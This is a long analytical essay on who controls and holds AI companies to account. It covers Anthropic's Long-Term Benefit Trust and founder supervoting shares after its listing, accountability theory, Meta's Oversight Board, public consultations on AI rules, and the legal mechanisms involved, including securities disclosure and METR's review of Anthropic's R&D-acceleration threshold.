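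On October 7, 2026, more than three years after Anthropic announced the Trust, the agreement that governs it was still not public. Neither was a separate voting agreement that the Trust appears to have signed, which loops noted could require it to appoint directors in certain ways. Bilanz still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed on October 22, four days before Anthropic published its filing. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard of openness, this secrecy was a serious fault, because the documents governed the body that chooses most of Anthropic's board.

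A vacant board seat can weaken the Trust as much as an undisclosed clause can. Jay Kreps, one of the directors the Trust had chosen, resigned in May 2026, and by early October the Trust had not replaced him, though it could have done so at any time. That left three directors whom the Trust had chosen: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The other three were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. If the board split 3–3, for example over whether to release a model, the charter let Dario Amodei, as chief executive, break the tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

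### What the stock listing changed

Anthropic's founders had no special voting rights before 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that each founder held a modest, roughly equal stake, and that together they would have had limited voting power once the company had public shareholders. The company was preparing supervoting shares for them by August and asked stockholders to approve the plan in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

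The general vote elects the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The founders jointly hold a share, called Class F, that carries 50.1% of this vote, and the ordinary shares, called Class A, carry the other 49.9%. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold nonvoting Class N shares. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain matters.

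Investors lost the right to fill a board seat in the process. Anthropic had created the seat in 2023 so that the board would always hear investors' perspective. The founders' votes now also decide who holds it.

The founders also own Class A shares, about 240 million each according to Lichtenberg. At the offering price, their combined holding is about 9% of the company. If all seven vote the same way, they therefore cast at least 54% of the general vote.

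Any four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share votes, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). If no four agree, the share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if the founders are deadlocked and Class A holders vote 60 to 40 in favor of a proposal, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40 and the proposal passes. Ordinary shareholders can therefore decide a vote, but only when the founders lack a majority.

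The group in control could also shrink. The Class F share lapses only after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If three founders were left and the same majority rule applied, two of them could direct 50.1% of the vote.

After the share lapses, the board would divide into three groups of similar size serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Public shareholders would then have a decisive vote, but only over the three seats that the Trust doesn't fill. The staggered terms would matter more if the Trust's share also lapsed, because someone who had bought most of the stock would need two annual elections to replace a majority of the seven directors.

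The argument for the Trust counts against the Class F share. Anthropic wanted trustees with no financial stake to choose directors because people who profit from the company might neglect the public. Each founder's Class A stock was worth about $20 billion at the offering price, or about $4 billion after the donations they have pledged. Anthropic defends the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They know the technology, and their votes protect the company from a buyer who cares only about profit. Those are sensible reasons, but accepting them means relying on the good intentions of seven people with money at stake, which the Trust was meant to make unnecessary.

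Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to oversee board nominations. Because the Trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" and is exempt from this rule. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominations and governance committee. The trustees can still choose whomever they like for the four seats they elect.

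### Who can do what

The table applies Delaware's usual corporate rules to a full board of seven. Anthropic's charter may set stricter requirements for some decisions.

| Decision | The Trust | The founders' Class F vote | Public shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | Yes, if all four of its directors agree | Not alone, since it elects only three directors | No |
| Block a model release | Only through its directors | Not alone, though founders who are executives can hold a model back | No |
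| Amend the charter | Its four directors can block an amendment if they stay united | Can block one, and can approve one that the board proposes | Only if the founders are deadlocked |
| Abolish or override the Trust | By agreement with others | Unsettled; perhaps together with employees | Apparently not without the founders |

Four votes on the board are enough to dismiss Dario Amodei. The trustees can't dismiss him themselves, but they can replace any director they appointed who refuses to. The founders could keep him on the board as one of their three directors, but not in his job. Handling the consequences may be harder than winning the vote, though, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023. The other founders include Anthropic's president and its chief science officer, and if they left with him and took many of the researchers, the Trust would control a much weaker company.

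Stopping a release would be harder for the trustees, mainly because of time. Before the launch, they would have to persuade or replace their directors, and the board would then have to overrule management. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan's experience at a company that has to prove its drugs safe before selling them seems useful. OpenAI's equivalent committee can halt a release under a contract with California, but Anthropic has no known agreement of that kind with any public official.

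The board must propose any charter amendment, and holders of a majority of the votes must then approve it. The founders can supply that majority by themselves. They also elect three directors, so they would need the support of only one of the Trust's four directors to propose an amendment. Delaware law gives a class of stock a separate vote on changes that would harm its special rights, which should protect the Trust from an amendment aimed directly at its Class T share.

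Sources disagree about who can override the Trust. In 2023 Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that would let large supermajorities of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. Longterm Wiki, which relies partly on automated checks, reports that an earlier charter eventually set this majority at 85% of the voting power, or allowed a different route that depended on 75% of the founders' voting stock. But loops found nothing in the October 2026 charter that let other stockholders override the Trust, and converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock needed the Trust's own consent. loops therefore presumed that the override was in the unpublished trust agreement. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the filing after Anthropic released it, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the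 Trust.

These accounts may describe different documents from different dates, and they don't settle what the rule is now. If overriding the Trust still takes 85% of all votes, including the founders' 50.1%, the founders would also need about 70% of the Class A votes, and nobody could reach 85% without the founders. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders would instead need the support of the workforce, probably through the Class E shares, and outside investors might have no part in it. The Trust's power over the board would then last only as long as the founders and employees accepted it. Anthropic's employees would have a legal way to help remove that constraint, beyond the threat to leave that OpenAI's staff could make in 2023.

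The June headline's claim that Wall Street could veto Anthropic's mission has looked weaker since the listing, because investors would probably need the founders' support to do so. The trustees' independence from the founders is much less certain.

### Founders at Meta, Alphabet and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta but casts about 60% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have slightly more than half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, through a similar class of stock. The founders of Meta and Alphabet can therefore elect their companies' whole boards, whereas Anthropic's founders elect only three of seven directors. If the Trust can really act against the founders' wishes, Anthropic's leaders are more constrained than Meta's or Alphabet's.

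Anthropic's founders are less exposed to the financial consequences of their votes than Zuckerberg, Page and Brin, who get their votes from shares they own. Those three lose money if they run their companies badly, and they lose votes if they sell enough of their stock. After giving away 80% of their shares, Anthropic's founders will together own about 2% of the company but still direct 50.1% of the general vote. This weakens both their incentive to chase profit, which was part of the aim, and the ordinary financial penalty for bad decisions.

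Meta's outside shareholders have repeatedly cast most of their votes for proposals to give every share one vote, but Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, holds a majority of the votes and has defeated the proposals each time.

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation, but no separate body protected its public purpose. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped that status by May 2024 without announcing it, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. Anthropic would find it harder to drop its own status, because the directors chosen by the Trust could refuse to propose the change. But if the founders persuaded one of those directors, they could pass the amendment with their own votes under Delaware's usual rules.

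### Protection from investors and answering to the public

The Class F share protects Anthropic equally from a hedge fund that wants less safety testing and higher profits next quarter and from a pension fund that wants more safety testing. Because it works against every outside shareholder, its value to the public depends entirely on the people it protects.

Anthropic used a stronger word in 2023, when it wrote that a majority of its directors would have "accountability to the Trust as well as to stockholders". That is a fair description of the directors' position, because the trustees can question the directors they elected, judge their answers and remove them.

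The trustees answer mostly to one another, through votes on who serves the next one-year term. In an ordinary trust, beneficiaries can sue a negligent trustee. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose rather than beneficiaries, so the people whom Anthropic's models might harm have no rights as beneficiaries. The original terms let the company and large groups of long-term stockholders enforce the trust, but members of the public have no such right. Because Anthropic was never a charity, it didn't have to negotiate its structure with an attorney general, as OpenAI did.

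If criminals used an Anthropic model to shut down a hospital, a patient who thought the release was reckless could write to the trustees, but the trustees wouldn't have to reply. The trustees could publish a yearly account of how they chose the company's directors and what they asked of those directors, but they could stop whenever they liked.

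## What accountability requires, and whether company-run consultation provides it

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a paper on the European Union, defines an actor as accountable if it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. An outsider can check whether a company meets this definition. People often use the word more loosely, for a company that publishes a lot, means well or listens to its users, but a company can do all of this without having to answer to anyone.

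When a health inspector finds mice in a restaurant kitchen, for example, the owner has to explain them, and the inspector can reject the explanation and close the restaurant. The inspection would not hold the owner accountable if the inspector could only write a letter of complaint, or if the owner could choose which rooms she saw.

Under Bovens's definition, the duty to explain can be informal or even self-imposed, as when an organization volunteers for an audit, so a company can in principle create a forum for itself. But the company has to feel obliged to come forward, and it can't be free to give whatever account it likes. Consequences can also be informal, such as bad publicity, and can come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman who exposes waste usually can't punish anyone, but a parliament can act on her findings.

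Bovens thinks accountability requires the possibility of consequences, which separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". Some scholars think explanation and debate are enough.

### Openness, listening and good intentions

Transparency helps a forum hold a company to account, but it doesn't create the forum. Anthropic has promised a report on its Public Benefit Fund, for instance, and anyone will be able to read it. The report would become part of an accountability relationship if some body could question Anthropic about it and act if the answers were inadequate.

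Consultation mostly happens before a decision, while accountability comes afterwards. A company that asks 1,000 people how its chatbot should behave has consulted them, but it is accountable to them only if they can later make it explain why the chatbot behaves differently from how they said it should.

In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which is a quality of the actor, from accountability as a mechanism, which is a relationship in which the actor answers to a forum. The pledge by Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their wealth is some evidence of virtue, but it gives nobody the standing to question them.

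*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane 2005) also distinguishes accountability from checks and balances, which stop an action before it happens. A president's veto is a check, while impeachment holds an official to account. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee uses a check when it delays a model's release. The OpenAI Foundation would hold a director to account if it removed her for approving a reckless one.

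### Who is entitled to an answer

People who agree on what accountability is can still disagree about whether an organization is accountable. Grant and Keohane trace this disagreement to two models of who is entitled to hold power-holders to account. In the delegation model, power-holders answer to those who entrusted them with power, while in the participation model they answer to the people their decisions affect.

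The World Bank is accountable to some people but not to others. Its officials answer to the governments that created and fund it, so they think of the Bank as accountable, and they ask whom the campaigners outside represent. The campaigners rightly reply that the Bank doesn't answer to the poor people whose lives its loans change.

An AI company looks fairly accountable under the delegation model, since its chief executive answers to the board and the board answers to whoever elects it. But Grant and Keohane point out that multinational firms hold a good deal of power that nobody delegated to them. A translator who lost her work to AI never entrusted Anthropic or OpenAI with anything, so only the participation model gives her a claim to an answer from them.

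That model has the same problem of scope as the all-affected principle. As Grant and Keohane note, it could let everyone who buys gasoline take part in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. They therefore identify seven mechanisms that work without a world electorate. Superiors can discipline subordinates, one organization can supervise another, and funders can withhold money. Courts can impose penalties. Investors and customers can leave, peer organizations can withdraw support, and a bad reputation can damage an organization's standing with the wider public.

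Concern for reputation can help hold a company accountable even where no law applies. In the late 1990s activists attacked Nike over conditions in its contractors' factories, although the company had not necessarily broken any laws. An AI company that cares about its reputation is open to similar pressure. But the translator isn't a customer who can leave, and she would need many allies before her opinion of OpenAI could harm the company.

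Pressure alone isn't accountability either. Grant and Keohane require both sides to broadly accept what the standards are and who has the authority to apply them. OpenAI's staff forced the board to back down in 2023 by threatening to leave, but nobody had given them the authority to judge the board.

### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019. The council would review the company's AI projects and plans, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019). It would make recommendations on subjects such as facial recognition and publish a report at the end of the year, according to NDTV's *Google launches global council to advise on AI and tech ethics*.

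Google chose the council's eight members, including Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Thousands of employees signed an open letter demanding her removal over her views on transgender people, gay people and immigrants (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*). Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned, saying the council wasn't "the right forum for me", according to IT Pro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*. On April 4, Google added a note to its announcement, Walker's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), saying the council "can't function as we wanted" and that Google was going "back to the drawing board".

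Google had an understandable reason to want a conservative on the council, since a group its staff found congenial would have been less representative of the country. But Google had picked every member itself, so anyone defending James's seat had to defend Google's choice. If a parliament or professional body had sent her, it would at least have had its own reason to object when Google dissolved the council.

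Google closed the council after nine days, before it had published anything. Even if the council had survived, Google would have had no duty to take its advice and could still have closed it at any time.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is a much more serious attempt. It grew out of Facebook's 2018 scandals, including Cambridge Analytica's misuse of personal data and Facebook's failures over hate speech in Myanmar, according to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. It began work in 2020 with academics, journalists and people from civil society as members. Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results* explains that the Board hears selected appeals from users and makes binding rulings on whether Meta was right to remove a post or leave it up. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules, but Meta doesn't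 have to adopt them.

The Oversight Board's review of individual posts has nearly all the parts of accountability that Bovens describes. The Board can question Meta, judge its answers and overrule its decisions. In the 2026 case *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, Meta had decided to leave up a deepfake of a British local politician, and the Board ordered its removal because the video contained hate speech against refugees.

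Questioning is the weakest part of the accountability that Facebook's Oversight Board provides. After Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely in January 2021, the Board asked the company 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two others only in part. A court could have ordered it to answer. The Board upheld the suspension but ruled that Facebook couldn't leave it open-ended, and Facebook then set a term of two years.

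Meta's obligations are looser when the Board recommends a rule change. The company has to respond within 60 days, and it implemented about 75% of the more than 300 recommendations it received between 2020 and 2025, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) says the company has answered 326 recommendations.

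A duty to reply to outsiders is rare, and three-quarters is a good rate. But the rate counts a small change in wording the same as an expensive change in how Meta works. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board told Meta to develop a way to measure whether its election safeguards work, and to share the results. The Oversight Board (2026) complained this October that Meta still had no public measures of this kind. The complaint came after Meta wrongly removed an Instagram account belonging to the "No Kings" protest movement before the American midterms, and wrongly restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

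Meta also decides which large questions reach the Board. In May 2022 it withdrew a request for guidance on posts about Russia's war in Ukraine, a decision the Board called "disappointing", according to Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022). In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech, which apply to billions of posts. The Board can overrule Meta on individual posts, but it had no power to stop these changes. In April, it said Meta had announced them "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure".

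In Grant and Keohane's list, funders hold the organizations they fund to account, and the Board's funder is the company it is supposed to judge. Meta tried to limit this problem by paying into a trust. The Oversight Board says Meta can't take the money back and the trust can spend it only on the Board's work. But Meta still decides how much to give next time. It gave $130 million at the start and $150 million in 2022 for three years, or $50 million a year. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three more years. This May it added $13 million, which will keep the Board running through 2028, according to Carozza in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*.

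The decline may reflect savings or a smaller workload, and the Board's October statement was forthright. In June the Board had also said that Meta's way of banning accounts raises "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). So Meta's funding doesn't seem to have stopped the Board from criticizing the company, but the Board's existence after 2028 depends on Meta.

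Turner calls the Board an "industry-leading model of independent oversight". Platformer's *Oversight Board* concludes that after five years "few are satisfied with the result". Meta does answer for its treatment of particular posts, while most companies in this field do not answer for any decision, but it answers much less for its rules.

### Asking the public how AI should behave

AI companies have mostly chosen to consult ordinary people rather than appoint experts to judge the companies. The table compares the main consultations with the two councils.

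| Exercise | Who took part | Result | What the company had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's advisory council, 2019 | 8 members chosen by Google | Closed after nine days | Nothing |
| Meta's Oversight Board, since 2020 | Appointed experts | Binding case rulings; 326 recommendations answered | Obey case rulings; answer recommendations within 60 days |
| Meta's Community Forums, 2022–2024 | Nearly 6,500 people, then more than 1,000 in each of two later forums | Opinions on harassment in virtual reality and on chatbots | No duty to adopt the results |
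| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | 10 teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Prototype methods of consultation | No duty to adopt the results |
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | A research model; one principle used in a released model | No duty to adopt the results |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users | Answers about how people use AI and what they hope for | No duty to act on the answers |
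| OpenAI's policy inbox, 2026 | More than 400 responses | Closed by June 9 | No duty to publish or answer the responses |

Most of the numbers for the public exercises come from *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* by Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who designs citizens' assemblies and advised OpenAI on its 2023 program.

Anthropic's experiment went furthest toward letting the public write rules for an AI system. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, it recruited a roughly representative group of American adults and asked them what rules a chatbot should follow. The group posted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online tool where people vote on one another's short statements.

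Anthropic then merged duplicates, kept the statements that won broad agreement, and rewrote them as principles. It trained one research model on the public's constitution and another on its own. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Landemore notes that the model trained on it was less biased in some areas.

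That result supports the idea that public input can improve a product. But Anthropic decided which statements to merge, how much agreement to require and what to do with the outcome. It used one of the public's principles, on respect for people with disabilities, to train a model that it released. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, written by a small internal team with help from Claude and a few outside experts. Landemore objects that the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude had no part in it.

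OpenAI's 2023 program paid outside teams to invent methods of consultation, but OpenAI said the results weren't meant to bind it, at least for the time being. Landemore thinks the program fell far short of what OpenAI could have supported. In August 2025, OpenAI used public input more directly. It surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and compared their views with its own rules. It then chose which of the differences to act on and changed some of the rules accordingly.

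Anthropic's interviews were far larger. In one week, an AI interviewer questioned people in 159 countries and 70 languages. But it interviewed only Claude users, so anyone who had lost a job to Claude and wanted nothing to do with it had no chance to say so.

The inbox for OpenAI's policy paper was open for about nine weeks, and 400 people wrote in. OpenAI promised to organize the feedback, and said in June that it was reviewing candidates for its research grants. In its announcement, it didn't promise to publish the responses or reply to them. An American agency that proposes a regulation has to answer the significant comments it receives, and a court can strike the regulation down if it doesn't. OpenAI was only offering ideas, so it had less to justify than an agency does, but outsiders can't tell whether any of the responses changed OpenAI's mind.

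### How much power changes hands

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for exercises like these. Its "Democracy Levels" measure how far a company, or any other body that decides alone, has handed a decision to a democratic process. The scale is modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars, where control passes in stages from the driver to the machine. The example in the table is a decision about what rules an AI system should follow when it tries to persuade people.

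| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the persuasion rules |
| L1 | Informs | The public makes recommendations, and the company interprets them as it likes |
| L2 | Specifies | The public writes usable rules, which apply unless the company vetoes them by a procedure set in advance |
| L3 | Binds | The company can't veto the rules if they are feasible |
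| L4 | Starts automatically | A binding process begins whenever a set condition arises, such as a new model |
| L5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes |

Ovadya and colleagues put Anthropic's 2023 experiment at L1, because it informed the company's work. The experiment could have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would accept or reject the public's principles, and L3 if it had promised to adopt them.

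Ovadya and colleagues put the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts at L4 and its policy opinions at L1. The split fits the Board's record well, but the Board's considerable power at L4 covers only a few dozen cases a year, on platforms with billions of users. The Board also isn't representative, as they acknowledge. They score representation separately from the levels, along with how well informed the participants are and whether outside watchdogs check that the company keeps its commitments, so a body of appointed experts can rank high on the levels without being very democratic. Two of the paper's authors work at Meta, though the group places Meta's Community Forums, which are designed to be representative, only at L1.

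The scale also doesn't measure accountability. Suppose a citizens' assembly at L3 ruled that OpenAI must wait 60 days between finishing a model and releasing it. If OpenAI released one after 30 days, somebody would still have to ask why and impose a penalty, and the assembly might have disbanded months earlier.

Ovadya and colleagues don't want every decision at L5. They think the case for sharing power is stronger for decisions such as how safe a model must be before release, which can have large effects on outsiders who can't easily avoid them.

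### The power to object

Cohen and Suzor argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (*Internet Policy Review*, 2024) that consultation needs to be accompanied by contestability, the ability of outsiders to challenge a decision and force a response. People have this ability when they can vote for an opposition party or take a decision to a court or an ombudsman.

Their case rests on what consultation tends to miss. Polls measure what most people want, but a threat such as online harassment may mainly affect a minority that is always outvoted. Discussion among a small group can handle this better, since participants have to give one another reasons. But the group may not include the people most at risk, and the company usually sets the questions. Interviews with people who work in AI suggest that commercial labs prefer "narrowly scoped, rapid input consultations" to asking the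 public which problems to work on. People who were excluded from the discussion, or whose question was never considered, therefore need a way to object afterwards.

Cohen and Suzor name three conditions for accountability. People must be able to organize, because challenging a decision takes money and expertise that few individuals have. Power must be divided so that the people who made a decision don't also judge complaints about it. Challengers also need information that doesn't come from the company.

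The AI companies do badly on all of them. Illustrators whom Anthropic's fund left out could form an association, but it would have no official way to appeal. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board they oversee. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee did not publicly name the models the committee had asked to delay, so an outsider who wanted to challenge a release couldn't find out what had worried the committee about earlier ones.

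Contestability also has drawbacks. If any group could suspend a release by objecting, a rival company could use that power, and rivals organize much more easily than illustrators do. Cohen and Suzor accept that different decisions should be open to challenge by different people and to different degrees. A right to a reasoned reply within 60 days, like the one Meta gives its Oversight Board, would be hard to abuse and easy to provide. Objections would need much better screening if they could stop a release.

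### Democracy-washing, or a beginning

Some critics think these exercises are worse than useless because they make a company look democratic while it keeps all the power, a practice usually called "democracy-washing". Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, mention the charge and note that large technology companies funded many of the projects, but prefer to judge the projects on their merits. They find the record mixed, and think that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions but might help people find information and hold leaders to account.

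An article in Democracy Technologies on OpenAI's 2023 grants argues that a company shouldn't commission and pay for a democratic process about how to regulate its own industry, and compares this to trusting an oil company to do the same. OpenAI suggested questions for the teams to explore, and the article says these left out the subjects on which critics attack the company most, such as copyright in its training data and its use of resources. OpenAI was also lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act. The article concludes that such exercises are probably a new form of lobbying.

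OpenAI had a partial answer, since it called its program a complement to government regulation, not a substitute. The article also allows that companies could usefully experiment with consultation on their internal affairs. For example, OpenAI might let its users and employees vote on whether to send the labeling of toxic material to poorly paid workers in Kenya, which would carry some risk for the company.

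Supporters of company-run democracy sometimes inadvertently strengthen the critics' case. Ovadya and colleagues tell companies that democratic processes cost much less than complying with regulation after the fact or being broken up under antitrust law. This may well be true, and it may persuade executives, but it is also the reasoning a critic would expect from a company.

The best reply is that democracy has usually started badly. Landemore points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. She wants AI companies to begin with what they can do quickly, using chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and shouldn't do. Live online discussions would then test the results, and citizens' assemblies and referendums would revise them if time allowed. She thinks governments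 may be too slow to start the process, but that they and the United Nations would have to make sure the companies don't end up owning it. Ovadya and colleagues add that some governments are undemocratic, and that public institutions could later adopt methods that companies try first.

Landemore acknowledges that a chatbot summarizing humanity's opinions might nudge them toward its own. She cites an *Economist* investigation of 25 leading models, which found that their apparent values were often more extreme than those of the average person in any of the 88 countries surveyed, and that they flattened the world's moral diversity.

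Her historical comparison is encouraging but leaves out how the exclusions ended. Those early constitutions bound the people in power and provided for elections, courts and amendments. Women who wanted the vote could use these institutions to fight for a definite right. A person left out of Anthropic's 2023 experiment could gain only a place in the next one, if Anthropic held it.

The record so far is not enough to support the optimists' view. The number of people Anthropic consulted rose from about 1,000 in 2023 to nearly 81,000 in 2025, but its next constitution gave the public no formal role. Anthropic's interviews would rank no higher than L1. OpenAI's 2025 survey is better evidence of progress because OpenAI changed some of its rules in response to public disagreement, though it kept the final say over all of them.

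In *Shared Code*, the Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic's partner in 2023, suggests a council of experts and ordinary people with rotating membership, as a more democratic successor to Meta's Oversight Board. Companies could send it their most divisive questions, and its decisions could be binding or advisory. The council would need real independence from the companies' leaders.

A smaller step would also be a fair test of whether these early efforts can develop further. Before it next revises Claude's constitution, Anthropic could publish the level of public support at which it will adopt a principle, and promise to give written reasons for any it rejects. This would move it from L1 to L2 with little difficulty, and outsiders could see whether it had kept its promise. If it hadn't, they could embarrass it, but they could not make it comply unless a court or regulator could enforce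 the promise.

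## Which existing laws make the companies answer

Several laws already let a court or regulator enforce what AI companies promise. Most give investors or state officials the right to act, and each covers only part of what the companies do.

### Suing over the duty to balance

Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance profit against other interests. SoftwareSeni describes this duty as enforceable, which is true in a narrow sense. Stockholders can sue over it if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million.

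Anthropic's listing therefore made such a lawsuit much easier to bring. At the offering price, 2% of the company was worth about $30 billion. The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), so $2 million buys about 20,600 shares, roughly a millionth of the company. A thousand people with about $2,000 each could qualify together. OpenAI is still private, so anyone suing its directors over the duty would need stock worth about $17 billion at the March valuation, and only a handful of investors own that much.

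Winning is much harder. A director satisfies the duty if she was informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. Directors who read the safety reports before approving a release would nearly always meet that standard, even if they gave the public's interests very little weight. A company's charter can also protect directors from paying damages for a failure to balance, so a successful stockholder might get a court order but no money. Delaware's courts have offered little guidance because hardly anyone has sued.

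The public can't sue, since under the statute directors owe no duty to a person merely because she has an interest in the public benefit. A translator who lost her work to AI could buy stock and sue with a group of other owners, but only as an investor, and generally only over decisions made while she owned the stock. An investor who thinks Anthropic gives away too much has the same right to sue and probably has more money for lawyers.

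Legislators barred the public from suing because balancing competing interests always disappoints someone. If a company delayed a model, hospitals that wanted it sooner and people who wanted it later could both sue.

The law also requires the company to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has served its public benefit and the people it affects. The directors choose the standards for measuring success. Unless its charter or bylaws say otherwise, the company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it.

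### What Anthropic had to tell investors

Securities law is much stricter about accuracy. A listed company must regularly report its finances and risks, and it can't mislead investors about anything material, meaning anything a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The SEC can seek fines and court orders, and the Justice Department can prosecute deliberate fraud. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment firms a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI.

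Investors can sue too, and the rules favor them most when the error is in a registration statement. The company is then liable even for an innocent mistake, while its directors and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated properly. Suppose Anthropic had left a serious danger out of its registration statement, and its shares fell to $60 when the truth emerged. An investor who bought at the $83 offering price could claim up to $23 a share, but a hospital harmed by the same danger would have no claim under securities law.

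That liability gives a company a strong reason to disclose news that is bad or might turn out to be. Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets it when it sees capabilities improving, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

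Anthropic described its position differently in three successive filings. On October 26 it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 10, states that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

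Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public learned of an important safety determination from a document written for people buying shares. Liability may help explain this. A 1995 law protects many corporate forecasts from investors' lawsuits if they come with adequate warnings, but not forecasts made in an IPO. The SEC's staff may also have asked for changes. The agency releases its correspondence with a company no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, which here means mid-December at the earliest.

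Anthropic still did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Mowshowitz thinks the original filing also played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Investors and the public may want different things from the same disclosure, since faster research could bring better products next year but leave less time to find out whether they are safe.

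### What Anthropic's outside reviewer could publish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has seen more of the evidence than investors have. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR had already criticized Anthropic's February risk report on the grounds that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic wrote that its research was accelerating by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version, which METR read, was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97,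 and thought the public version understated the acceleration.

The public statement was accurate if the factor was 1.97, but "roughly two" would have been far more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, though it agrees that they posed little catastrophic risk. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

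Securities law can punish a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it omits, but it protects people who trade securities. If Anthropic understated how fast it was improving, the most likely financial victim was an employee who sold shares for too little, because the news might have raised their price. The law would not protect people who worried about losing control of AI but had not traded shares.

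METR's later assessment covered progress up to October. Most of the team thought Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arguing on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report.

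Anthropic gave METR unreleased scores, internal training data and interviews with researchers, and METR kept control of its conclusions. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered but couldn't show them the redacted evidence.

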